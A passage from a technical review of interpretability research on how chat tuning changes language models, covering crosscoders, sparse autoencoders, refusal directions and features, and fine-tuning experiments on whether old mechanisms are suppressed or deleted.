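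Patching provides some evidence that tuning also changed the layers at which the model uses the information. Lu and colleagues replaced the activations for one sentence with those from a donor sentence of the same type, and compared donors that pointed to the right person with donors that pointed to the wrong one. In the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the right donor helped most at layers 18 to 20, and the probe worked best at layer 18. In the chat version, the right donor helped most at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. This could be a form of gating, in which the information remains available but affects the answer only in later layers. However, they ran this test on only one base and chat pair, and the effect in the chat version varied unevenly across layers.

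## What chat tuning adds: new features and refusal

A probe finds only what a researcher thought to look for. To find everything that tuning added or removed, researchers need a full list of what each model represents. They build such lists by training a second, much simpler network on the model's activations. So far they have mostly used these lists to look for what is new in chat models. Refusal is the obvious test case, because chat models decline many requests that their base models would answer.

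### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Each residual stream vector in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,304 numbers. The model represents far more concepts than that, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning. But only a few concepts matter for any one token, which is what lets a sparse autoencoder untangle them. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, and each one has its own direction in the stream. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a version that computes

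$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's vector, $z$ contains each feature's activation, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the 100 largest of 65,536 activations and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because so few features can be active for each token, a feature tends to specialise in something recognisable, such as Python programming.

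Features are part of the researchers' description of a model, unlike heads and neurons, which are components of the model itself. A concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the model, in the part of $x$ that the reconstruction leaves out.

Two dictionaries trained separately on a base model and its chat version would be hard to compare, because their entries wouldn't line up. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to solve this problem. A crosscoder reads the vectors of both models on the same text, computes one activation $f_j$ for each feature, and reconstructs both vectors from the same activations:

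$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature therefore has two decoder vectors, one per model. If a feature's base vector has a length of zero, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model. The usual measure compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)} + 1\right)$$

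A feature whose vector is equally long in both models scores 0.5. A feature that only the chat model uses scores 1, and one that only the base model uses scores 0. Researchers count features above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. A feature whose vector is twice as long in the chat model scores 0.75 and fits none of these classes, although tuning might have amplified a feature that already existed.

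### Why the usual penalty produces false chat-only features

The original crosscoder keeps its descriptions short by adding a penalty to the training loss, called an L1 penalty. For each feature, the penalty is

$$f_j\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too.

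If a concept is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model, including it in the base reconstruction improves the fit only slightly. That improvement may be smaller than the penalty for a nonzero base vector, in which case training shrinks the base vector to zero. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

The penalty can also split a shared concept into two features. Suppose both models represent apologies by the same vector of length 1, with an activation of 5. One shared feature has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with an activation of 5, have a combined penalty of 5 × (0 + 1) + 5 × (1 + 0) = 10. Both versions reconstruct the two models equally well, so the training loss is the same, but the split version looks as if tuning had deleted one concept and added another.

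Minder and colleagues therefore used BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the most active features per batch of text; they kept an average of 100 per token. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes weak base vectors to zero. Splitting a concept into two features now uses two of the available places instead of one.

They trained both kinds of crosscoder on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chat conversations. Each dictionary had 73,728 features.

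| Class | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

To check which chat-only features were genuine, they measured how much of each feature's chat vector was present in the base model's activations on the same texts. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed this test, while most of the 134 from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Crosscoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The thousands of concepts that tuning seemed to have added to Gemma were therefore mostly a product of the L1 penalty used to train the crosscoder.

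### Base-only features as candidates for deletion

If tuning deleted a concept, it should appear in a crosscoder as a base-only feature, one that the base model uses and the chat model doesn't. The drop from 1,437 such features to 5 suggests that tuning deleted very little from this layer. Some of the original 1,437 clearly had a counterpart in the chat model. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only feature whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active on different texts, and in some pairs they were almost never active on the same text. In that 60%, both models represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, as one would expect from gating.

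But the count of five is probably too low. BatchTopK favours shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The chat model's activations are also larger, which moves every feature's score away from the base-only end. The crosscoder explains about 87% of the variation in the activations, so a deleted concept that was rare or weak could be in the remaining 13%.

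A base-only feature also doesn't prove deletion, even if the crosscoder is accurate, because an untried prompt might still activate it in the chat model. Researchers could test for deletion by adding the feature's vector to the chat model's activations and checking whether the later layers respond as they do in the base model. If they do, any deletion would be limited to the part of the network that produces the feature.

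Minder and colleagues did not run such a test and left the base-only features largely unexplored. Later studies have tested crosscoder features causally, but in other kinds of model pairs. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) amplified and ablated non-shared features in ten models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as synthetic documents about baking a cake. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used steering (adding a feature's direction to the activations) to check differences between unrelated models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Neither study shows whether chat tuning deletes features from a base model.

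### The chat-only features that survive

The 134 chat-only features make up 0.2% of the BatchTopK dictionary, and many have a clear meaning. Minder and colleagues found features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, requests that lack necessary information, requests to summarise or rewrite, jokes, and the length of the answer the user wants. Several concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes about groups of people, and a third activates after the model has refused.

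To test whether such features matter, the researchers took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat vectors of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the predictions differed from the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest chat scores, to match the number from the L1 crosscoder. On the opening tokens of the answer, adding the top half of these features closed 50% of the gap between base and chat activations, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. Adding all the features closed 78%.

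The features with the highest chat scores therefore carry much of what the chat model's upper layers need at the start of an answer. But the test used only the chat model's upper layers, so it can't show whether the base model's upper layers could use the same features. In Zhou's mixed models, changes to the late layers had much less effect when the layers below came from the base model, which had already shown that the two halves depend on each other.

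For 40% of the chat-only features, most activations occur on the chat template's markers. When the researchers used the chat model's activations only at these markers and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as with the top half of the features. Loos and Eberle likewise found that fine-tuned behaviors depended heavily on what the model stored at these tokens.

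The refusal features can also cause refusals. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding the feature for harmful instructions to its activations. The model replied that it couldn't provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. When they added the feature for stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalisations. In both cases, it still went on to discuss cheesemaking. So these two features affect how an answer begins, and later computation can partly override them.

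### Whether a chat-only feature is new

A chat-only feature could be a new concept or an old one that now responds to something else. Suppose the base model has a feature for threats that is active in crime fiction, and tuning makes the same direction also active at the end of a harmful request. An ideal crosscoder would describe this with a shared feature for the fiction and a chat-only feature for the request, even though only the trigger is new. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of the method. Their check for genuine chat-only features doesn't solve the problem, because it tests for the concept in the base model only on texts where the chat model uses it.

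One of their results counts against the simplest kind of reuse, in which a chat-only feature is an old concept with a new trigger. If that were the case, the dictionary should also contain a shared or base-only feature with nearly the same direction, but they found no such match with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Tuning could still have combined several old features or slightly changed the direction of one.

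Galichin and colleagues argue that chat models are more likely to reuse the base model's features than to have many new ones. They trained sparse autoencoders only on base models and web text, then applied them to the chat versions. If tuning created many new concepts, these autoencoders should describe the chat models badly. In six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they described the chat models almost as well as the base models. Switching from web text to chat conversations increased the unexplained share of the variation by about 5%, a larger effect than switching from the base model to the chat model, which added another 2 to 3%.

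Galichin and colleagues then examined the tokens of web text on which the base and chat vectors differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the active features in the two models overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.5. The base dictionary could still describe the chat vectors, but with different entries. They call this feature drift, meaning that the features stay the same while tuning changes when and how strongly they are active.

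The overlap needs a baseline, however, because the researchers selected these tokens for having different vectors, so different features were bound to be active. A large dictionary can also approximate a new direction by combining old ones, so a good reconstruction shows that base features are enough to describe the chat model, but not that the chat model computes with them.

### Refusal features in Gemma

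Earlier research found that a single direction in a chat model's activations can control refusal. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Galichin and colleagues tested whether features from the base model could account for this direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

They ranked the features in each model, chat and base, by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. They then combined the features from each list to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible. The combination from the chat list reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, compared with 0.34 for the base list.

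The researchers added these approximate directions to the chat model's activations on harmless requests. The direction built from the chat list caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the one built from the base list. All the features in both lists came from a dictionary trained on the base model, so they were already useful for describing that model before tuning. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning connected existing features to harmful requests.

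Two details weaken that conclusion. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length ($0.51^2 = 0.26$). The rest could be many weaker base features or something new. The prompt formats also differed, as in the study of sycophancy heads. The researchers read the chat model's activations at the last token of the chat template and the base model's at a line break after the request, so the small overlap of 5 in 64 may be partly due to the template.

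### Base models that already refuse

Base models may already use some of their features for refusal, in which case tuning would not be giving those features a new role. In an informal study posted on an online forum in September 2024, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The base models received the requests in the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant, and answers counted as refusals if they opened with phrases such as "I cannot".

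When a base model's prompt shows an assistant receiving a harmful request, a refusal is a likely continuation. The same request might not produce a refusal if the prompt contains no assistant. In that sense, context already gated the base models' refusals before tuning.

The study also tested whether base and chat models use the same mechanism. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, but also made it refuse harmless ones. The base model's later layers can evidently turn this direction into a refusal without chat tuning. In Gemma and Qwen, further tests confirmed that the base model's own refusals depend on the direction. This is good evidence that tuning strengthened an existing mechanism in those two models.

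This need not conflict with the small overlap that Galichin and colleagues found, because the two results concern different parts of the mechanism. Their result suggests that tuning changed which features respond to a harmful request. The forum study shows that the later steps, from the refusal direction to the words of a refusal, also work in the base model. Tuning could have connected new triggers to an output the base model already had. The two studies used Gemma models of different sizes, though, so nobody has shown both parts of this account in the same model.

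Commenters objected that these may not be pure base models. Web text collected since late 2022 contains many transcripts of ChatGPT conversations, including refusals. The developers of Qwen2, the successor to one of the models in the study, say they added instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models to pretraining. If a base model learned to refuse from chat transcripts, then its pretraining already included some instruction tuning, and its refusal mechanism resembles the chat model's because both come from the same kind of data.

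LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT, but the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia-12B, whose training data is also older than ChatGPT, refused 13% in a user's test. Refusal therefore doesn't require ChatGPT transcripts in the training data.

However, the reply is stronger for the behaviour than for the mechanism. LLaMA's refusals were short, and some said that the model didn't understand the request, whereas Vicuna, its chat version, gave long moral explanations. Vicuna's direction could cause refusals in LLaMA, but the tests that confirmed a common mechanism in Gemma and Qwen failed in LLaMA. So the clearest evidence that a refusal mechanism survives from the base model comes from Gemma and Qwen, which may have seen chat data in pretraining. LLaMA also produced the weakest text of the three, and its lower ability could explain the difference instead.

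In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that more recent base models vary a lot in how often they refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen3-8B refused 17.2% of them, Llama-3.1-8B 6.0% and Gemma-2-9B 0.4%. This fits the suspicion that Qwen's developers use more chat-like data in pretraining. Galichin and colleagues offer the same explanation for why their base dictionaries transferred especially well to Qwen chat models. Because base models from different families start with different tendencies to refuse, the same tuning may create refusal in one model and only strengthen it in another.

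### Detecting sensitive content without refusing

A model must recognise a sensitive request before it can refuse it selectively, but recognising it doesn't guarantee a refusal. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied this with questions about topics that the Chinese government censors, because models from different developers answer them very differently.

Linear probes separated the sensitive questions from ordinary ones perfectly in all nine models and at every layer tested. This means very little, because the same probes also separated questions about food from questions about technology, and even prompts with randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers per activation vector, a linear probe can separate almost any two groups.

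Frank therefore trained each probe on five of the six sensitive topics and tested it on the sixth. A probe that had only memorised its training prompts would score at chance on the sixth. Across the eight models he tested, accuracy at the best layer was between 94% and 100%, so the models represent political sensitivity as something common to several topics.

Four of these models gave very different answers to the same 32 items in Chinese. According to human reviewers, Qwen2.5-7B wrote government propaganda in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek-R1-7B in 78%. GLM-4-9B was accurate in 88% and refused 12%, while Phi-4-mini evaded the question in 59%. A probe's accuracy at detecting the topic therefore doesn't predict what the model will do. Frank uses the term "routing" for the learned process that connects a detected topic to a kind of response.

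He presents Yi-1.5-9B as a model with detection but no routing. Probes detected the topic of the political questions, but Yi refused none of them in English and 6.2% in Chinese. If he is right, a model can recognise sensitive content without having any mechanism that acts on it, and tuning would have to add or activate that mechanism separately.

The evidence for Yi is weak, however. Frank excluded the model from his main results because of problems with the data, and it isn't among the eight models in the test on held-out topics. The only remaining evidence is the kind of probe accuracy that he showed to be uninformative. A low refusal rate also doesn't rule out routing. In his own results, Qwen3.5-4B refused none of the 16 Chinese questions, but its answers received the highest possible score for government framing.

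The comparison also can't show that tuning caused the differences, because the four models come from different developers and differ in their pretraining data as well as their tuning. Qwen might write propaganda because its pretraining text contained more of it. Testing each model's base version on the same questions would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning.

### A trigger head and the heads that follow it

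Frank proposes that the routing may begin at the trigger head he found in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. He located it by comparing how the model processes a sensitive prompt and a harmless one with the same structure. A signal for sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16, and the trigger head attends to the sensitive word. The later heads that amplify the signal, several of them in layers 22 and 23, attend mostly to formatting and position tokens.

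To test this order, Frank patched single heads in both directions between the harmless and sensitive prompts in each of 120 pairs. He measured how much less probable the harmless prompt's continuation became after the sensitive prompt. In the table, necessity is the share of this drop that disappears when a head's output in the sensitive run is replaced with its output from the harmless run, and sufficiency is the share that appears when the replacement is reversed. He also ablated each trigger head to see which later heads it affected.

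| Model | Layer of trigger head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects in Qwen are almost certainly real, but tiny. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the differences between paired prompts 10,000 times, and none of the results matched the head's combined score. But about 99% of the gap remains when the trigger head behaves as if the prompt were harmless, so most of the information must reach the later layers by other paths. The MLP blocks alone account for about 23% of the direct push towards refusal. Frank ran the exchange on only ten candidate heads in Qwen, so a stronger trigger could exist among the other 1,142.

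The head's effect on actual answers is also uncertain. Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests before its trigger head was ablated and 32 afterward. Intervening on groups of heads in several layers had a much larger effect. The Qwen prompts were political, and the model refused only nine of the 120 tested, so much of the gap may come from differences in what the model says about sensitive topics rather than from refusal. "Trigger" describes the head's place in the sequence, but the measurements don't show as much control over the outcome as the name implies.

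Frank reports these tests only for tuned models, so they can't show whether tuning created the chain, strengthened it or left it unchanged. Researchers could run the same prompt pairs through Qwen3-8B's base model to check whether the same layer-17 head already attends to the sensitive word and whether ablating it weakens the same later heads.

If the base model's head already attended to the sensitive word and the later heads already responded to it, tuning would at most have changed the strength of an existing chain, as Chen and colleagues found for the heads that carry a user's opinion. If the head attended to the word but the later heads didn't respond to it, tuning would have added the connection between them. If the head did something else, tuning would have given it a new function. The answer could also differ between models, since some base models already refuse far more than others.

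### Refusal under different tuning methods

If tuning only switches on a refusal circuit left over from pretraining, different tuning methods should activate roughly the same circuit in the same base model. Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods on each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was ordinary instruction tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, the second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and the third was ORPO, a preference tuning method that needs no reference model.

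All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. In all three models, the directions from instruction tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from tuning with reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, for example, their cosine similarity was still at least 0.72.

Nguyen and colleagues then patched individual heads and MLP blocks to find which ones contribute to refusal. Components with positive effects promote refusal, and those with negative effects suppress it. In Llama, one head in layer 30 had an effect of −0.33 after instruction tuning, −0.20 after tuning with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After tuning with reasoning, though, the most important component was an MLP block in layer 31, at +0.90. In Gemma, the important components all had similar positive effects after instruction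 tuning and ORPO, but a mixture of positive and negative effects after tuning with reasoning. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under every method.

So the circuit depends on both the tuning method and the base model. This is hard to reconcile with a single, finished refusal circuit that any tuning method turns on. It still allows for a weaker form of gating, in which the base model contains several components that can promote or suppress refusal and each method changes their strengths differently. The head in layer 30 of Llama fits this account, since its effect had the same direction under all three methods and differed only in size.

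Some of the differences may be noise. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new ranking of Gemma's components had a correlation with the original of only 0.45 after instruction tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. The rankings were more stable in Qwen, at 0.79 to 0.90. All training runs used the same random seed, so the study doesn't show how much two runs of one method would differ. The training data also differed, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000.

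The model tuned with reasoning is also harder to compare with the others, because it writes out its reasoning before it decides whether to refuse. If the researchers measured at the end of the request, as is usual, they measured the other models close to the decision and this one well before it. Its refusal signal would then look weaker and more spread out, even if the model later used the same components.

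The patching experiments in the main comparison also cover only the tuned models. Nguyen and colleagues found that in nearly all of them, patching even the first layer affected refusal, and they suggest that the models learned to represent harmful content during pretraining. Patching the three base models on the same prompts would test that suggestion and show which components of each tuned circuit already promoted refusal before tuning.

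## Fine-tuning experiments in which the original mechanism is known

A study of a released chat model can find a mechanism without showing where it came from, as happened with the trigger head for refusal. Researchers can avoid this problem by doing the fine-tuning themselves, starting with either a small model they built to have a known mechanism or a model with a circuit that others have already mapped. They can also train a control model that never had the ability being studied.

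### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, introduced the view that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. They studied two kinds of toy model. They made the first by writing a program that counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a string and compiling it into a transformer's weights with a tool called Tracr. They made the second by training a small transformer on strings from an artificial grammar until it could do several counting and indexing tasks, including counting "a". They then fine-tuned both models to count "b" instead.

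In a chosen share of the fine-tuning strings, "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", so the model could take a shortcut and find the number of "b"s by counting "a" and adding one. A model that does this computes $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the old computation and $g$, the wrapper, adds one. It gives wrong answers on strings where the shortcut does not work. Jain and colleagues saw this failure when only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining had concerned "b". When "b" had been common in pretraining, the model learned to count it properly, unless the shortcut worked on every fine-tuning string.

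To test whether the fine-tuned model could still count "a", the researchers searched for neurons whose removal improved its performance on the old task. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate (the size of each training step), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model worse at the new task. Removing so few neurons could hardly have created a counter, so the original must have survived fine-tuning.

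Linear probes gave a similar result, usually recovering the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's layers about as well as from the original's. Their accuracy fell only when "b" had been rare in pretraining and Jain and colleagues used a higher learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate. In the compiled model, the attention heads kept attending to "a" unless the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. The old computation therefore changed only at the higher learning rate in both models, but the kind of data that put it at risk differed.

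Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. When "b" had been common in pretraining, the model counted "a" perfectly again after 100 to 1,000 steps. When "b" had been rare, it took about 3,000. A control that had learned to count "b" but not "a" needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Relearning speed is a crude measure of how much of a mechanism is left, because in the rare case prior ability reduced the number of steps by only a third, even though pruning had shown that a model of this kind could still count.

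Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. These models had learned to include plot twists on request, and the researchers used three recipes to train them not to. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist, as judged by a GPT-3.5 classifier, as they retrained the models to write twists. It covers the higher of the two learning rates.

| Earlier training | Step 0 | Step 30 | Step 300 | Step 3,000 |
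|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and mix-and-match | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The second row is the most informative because its model started at 12%, the same as the control. After 30 steps, that model reached 56%, compared with 31% for the control. The other two models still wrote many twists before retraining, so tuning had only partly suppressed the behaviour. The numbers are also rough, since almost all are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from as few as 16 stories.

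In the counting experiments, the wrapper formed partly because Jain and colleagues put a shortcut into the data that made the old computation easy to reuse. Chat tuning would produce the same result only to the extent that models can build the new behaviour from abilities they already have.

### Changing which task the model infers

Fine-tuning can also hide an ability by changing how a model interprets its prompt. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argue that a model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the new data. Rewording the prompt can then recover the hidden ability.

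A small calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a model can do tasks A and B, and combines its general expectation with the evidence in the prompt:

$$\text{odds of A} = \text{prior odds of A} \times \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid A)}{P(\text{prompt} \mid B)}$$

Before tuning, the prior odds of task A to task B are 1. Tuning on task B alone lowers them to 1/100. Given an ambiguous prompt, equally likely under both tasks, the model now performs task A only 1% of the time and seems to have lost the ability. A prompt that is 1,000 times as likely under A raises the odds to 10, so the model performs task A 91% of the time. This is gating in the sense of the "Paris" example, because the computation for A never changed.

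Rewording the prompt doesn't always recover the old behavior, even when the old knowledge is intact. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. They then gave the models the first half of a sequence, written partly with the missing rules, to complete. The models still understood the first half, but they wrote the second half almost entirely with the rules from fine-tuning.

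This counts less against task inference than it may seem to. The original grammar chose each rule independently, so in pretraining, the presence of one of the rules that later went missing did not make the others more likely. A prompt containing one therefore gave the models no evidence that the old style was called for. In ordinary language, by contrast, a paragraph that begins in French usually continues in French.

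### Corrupting and restoring a circuit in GPT-2

In their GPT-2 experiments on sentences about Mark and Rebecca, Chhabra and colleagues tried a second kind of corruption besides random names, training the model to answer with the repeated name, "Mark". After five passes through 6,360 sentences, the logit for the correct name, "Rebecca", had gone from 3.55 above the logit for "Mark" to 11.06 below it.

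The name mover heads now promoted "Mark" instead of "Rebecca". The circuit's negative name movers, which normally suppress "Rebecca", now suppressed "Mark". This surprised Chhabra and colleagues because suppressing "Mark" works against the new task, but both changes would be expected if training had only redirected attention. Once the heads attend to "Mark", those that copy whatever they attend to will promote it, and those that suppress whatever they attend to will suppress it. Comparing the heads' OV weights before and after training would test this explanation.

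Ablating the S-inhibition heads earlier in the circuit had almost no effect in the corrupted model. That test alone would suggest that their function had been deleted. Yet retraining on correct sentences brought the original mechanism back. The circuit found after retraining reproduced 96% of the model's lead for the right name, and 95% in the model that had been corrupted with random names. The researchers saw the same sequence of strengthening, corruption and recovery in a GPT-2 circuit that compares years.

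The return of the same heads is better evidence that the original circuit survived than the speed of recovery is, because a newly built circuit could have used other heads. But the rest of the network had developed around the original heads, so even if their specific function had been lost, rebuilding it in the same place might have been easiest. Chhabra and colleagues compared the restored model with the original, and that comparison can't distinguish recovery from rebuilding.

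They also studied versions of GPT-2 that had been fine-tuned in more ordinary ways. In one that others had instruction-tuned on the Dolly dataset, the right name led by 5.39 logits, and the circuit found in that model reproduced 98% of the lead. Instruction tuning had apparently strengthened this skill slightly.

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) examines copying a list backwards, which pretrained models do much worse than copying it forwards. Forward copying depends on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. Anti-induction heads copy the token before that occurrence. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on each direction separately, using lists without repeated tokens.

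Training on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and training on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. In each fine-tuned model, ablating the heads that training had strengthened reduced accuracy to zero, while ablating the other type had no effect. A weaker form of this division was already present before fine-tuning. So a model can learn a task it does badly by strengthening heads it already has, and poor performance in a base model doesn't mean the mechanism is missing. Checking whether the model trained to copy backwards can still copy forwards would test directly for deletion.

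### When fine-tuning removes a mechanism

The grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues give the clearest account of how suppression can turn into loss. Their grammar builds 16-token sequences in four levels. At each level, a symbol expands into a pair of lower symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol had six interchangeable pairs. Fine-tuning used only three of the six, so the researchers could test separately whether a model still produces the omitted pairs and whether it still treats them as equivalent to the others. To test the latter, they replaced a pair used in fine-tuning with an omitted one of the same meaning and checked whether the model's internal state stayed the same.

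The share of missing pairs in the models' output soon fell from one half to nearly zero. The models continued to treat those pairs as equivalent to the permitted ones for orders of magnitude more steps. They eventually stopped doing this too, but only after up to ten million steps of fine-tuning, ten times as many as in pretraining.

The two kinds of change depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. With the Adam optimizer, each step moves a weight by roughly $\eta$. If the data consistently push the weight in one direction, it moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

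$$t_{\text{consistent}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

At three learning rates, the time until the models stopped writing the missing pairs followed the first formula, and the time until they stopped understanding them followed the second. Luo and colleagues conclude that the training data drive the suppression, while the accumulated noise of many small updates destroys the knowledge. They also changed the training loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The knowledge disappeared at the same pace as before, so continued suppression wasn't the cause.

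These formulas also explain why a low learning rate protects old mechanisms. Suppose tuning stops as soon as the behaviour has changed, after $D/\eta$ steps. The random drift by then is $\eta\sqrt{D/\eta} = \sqrt{\eta D}$. A learning rate ten times lower requires ten times as many steps but produces about a third as much drift. This fits the results of Jain and colleagues. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a very simple two-layer network, where high learning rates erased pretrained features that the new task didn't need and low rates kept the network close to its pretrained features.

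Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, speeds up the loss of the original mechanism. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, it takes effect over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Chhabra and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a coefficient of 0.1, which gives about a million steps, but their five passes took only 3,180. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slows the loss. When Luo and colleagues did this strongly enough, the knowledge survived the whole run and the models still stopped writing the missing pairs.

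The kind of data also matters. When the researchers replaced all the rules at one level, instead of dropping some of them, the models first performed as if they couldn't use that level or any level above it. They then had to relearn those levels one by one. The tests measured only how well the models had adapted to the new rules, so the old ones may still have been in the weights.

Even simple suppression involved more than adding a layer on top of the pretrained features. Luo and colleagues compared the real models with an approximation that keeps those features fixed. Only the lowest-level pairs disappeared as quickly in the approximation as in the real models, so suppressing the other pairs required small changes to the features.

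With natural language, the two stages were much closer together. The researchers pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on mixed English and French text, then continued with English only. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. Soon after step 100, the difference between real French sentences and sentences with their words shuffled began to fade from its internal states. One hundred steps is only 3.3 million tokens, or 0.1% of its pretraining. In two Qwen2.5-Coder models trained on particular formatting styles, Luo and colleagues saw the two stages separate only in limited cases.

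### What fast relearning can show

Fast relearning, the most common argument against deletion, is weak evidence unless the model is compared with a control that never had the ability. The control should have the same architecture and otherwise the same training, and should receive the same retraining data, ideally starting from the same score. A randomly initialised model is a poor control because it also lacks skills that help with almost any task.

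Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on ordinary games but excluded replies to check from the training loss, so the models saw these moves as input but were not trained to predict them. When the researchers put the replies back into the loss, the most advanced of these models learned to answer checks using 0.10 to 0.78% of the tokens that a randomly initialised model needed, or 3.1 to 7.5% when counting a warm-up phase without those replies in the loss. A model can therefore learn a skill it was never trained on so quickly that it appears to be recovering an existing one.

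They then compared these models with others that had learned the skill and lost it, either because the researchers withdrew the training signal or because they deliberately trained the skill away. From the same starting performance, the models without earlier training needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill. In models of molecular notation, the factor was 4 to 11. For subject–verb agreement in web text, it was only 0.8 to 2.7, but there the attempted removal had not reduced performance to the level of the untrained models.

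The factor of 5 to 20 is good evidence that something specific to the skill survived. It may understate how much survived, because the control models already had some of the relevant ability. Chess models trained only on games without any checks still gave the move actually played the top rank among the legal replies 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for models with full training. Much of the mechanism evidently comes from learning the rest of chess, so only the remainder can produce a difference in relearning.

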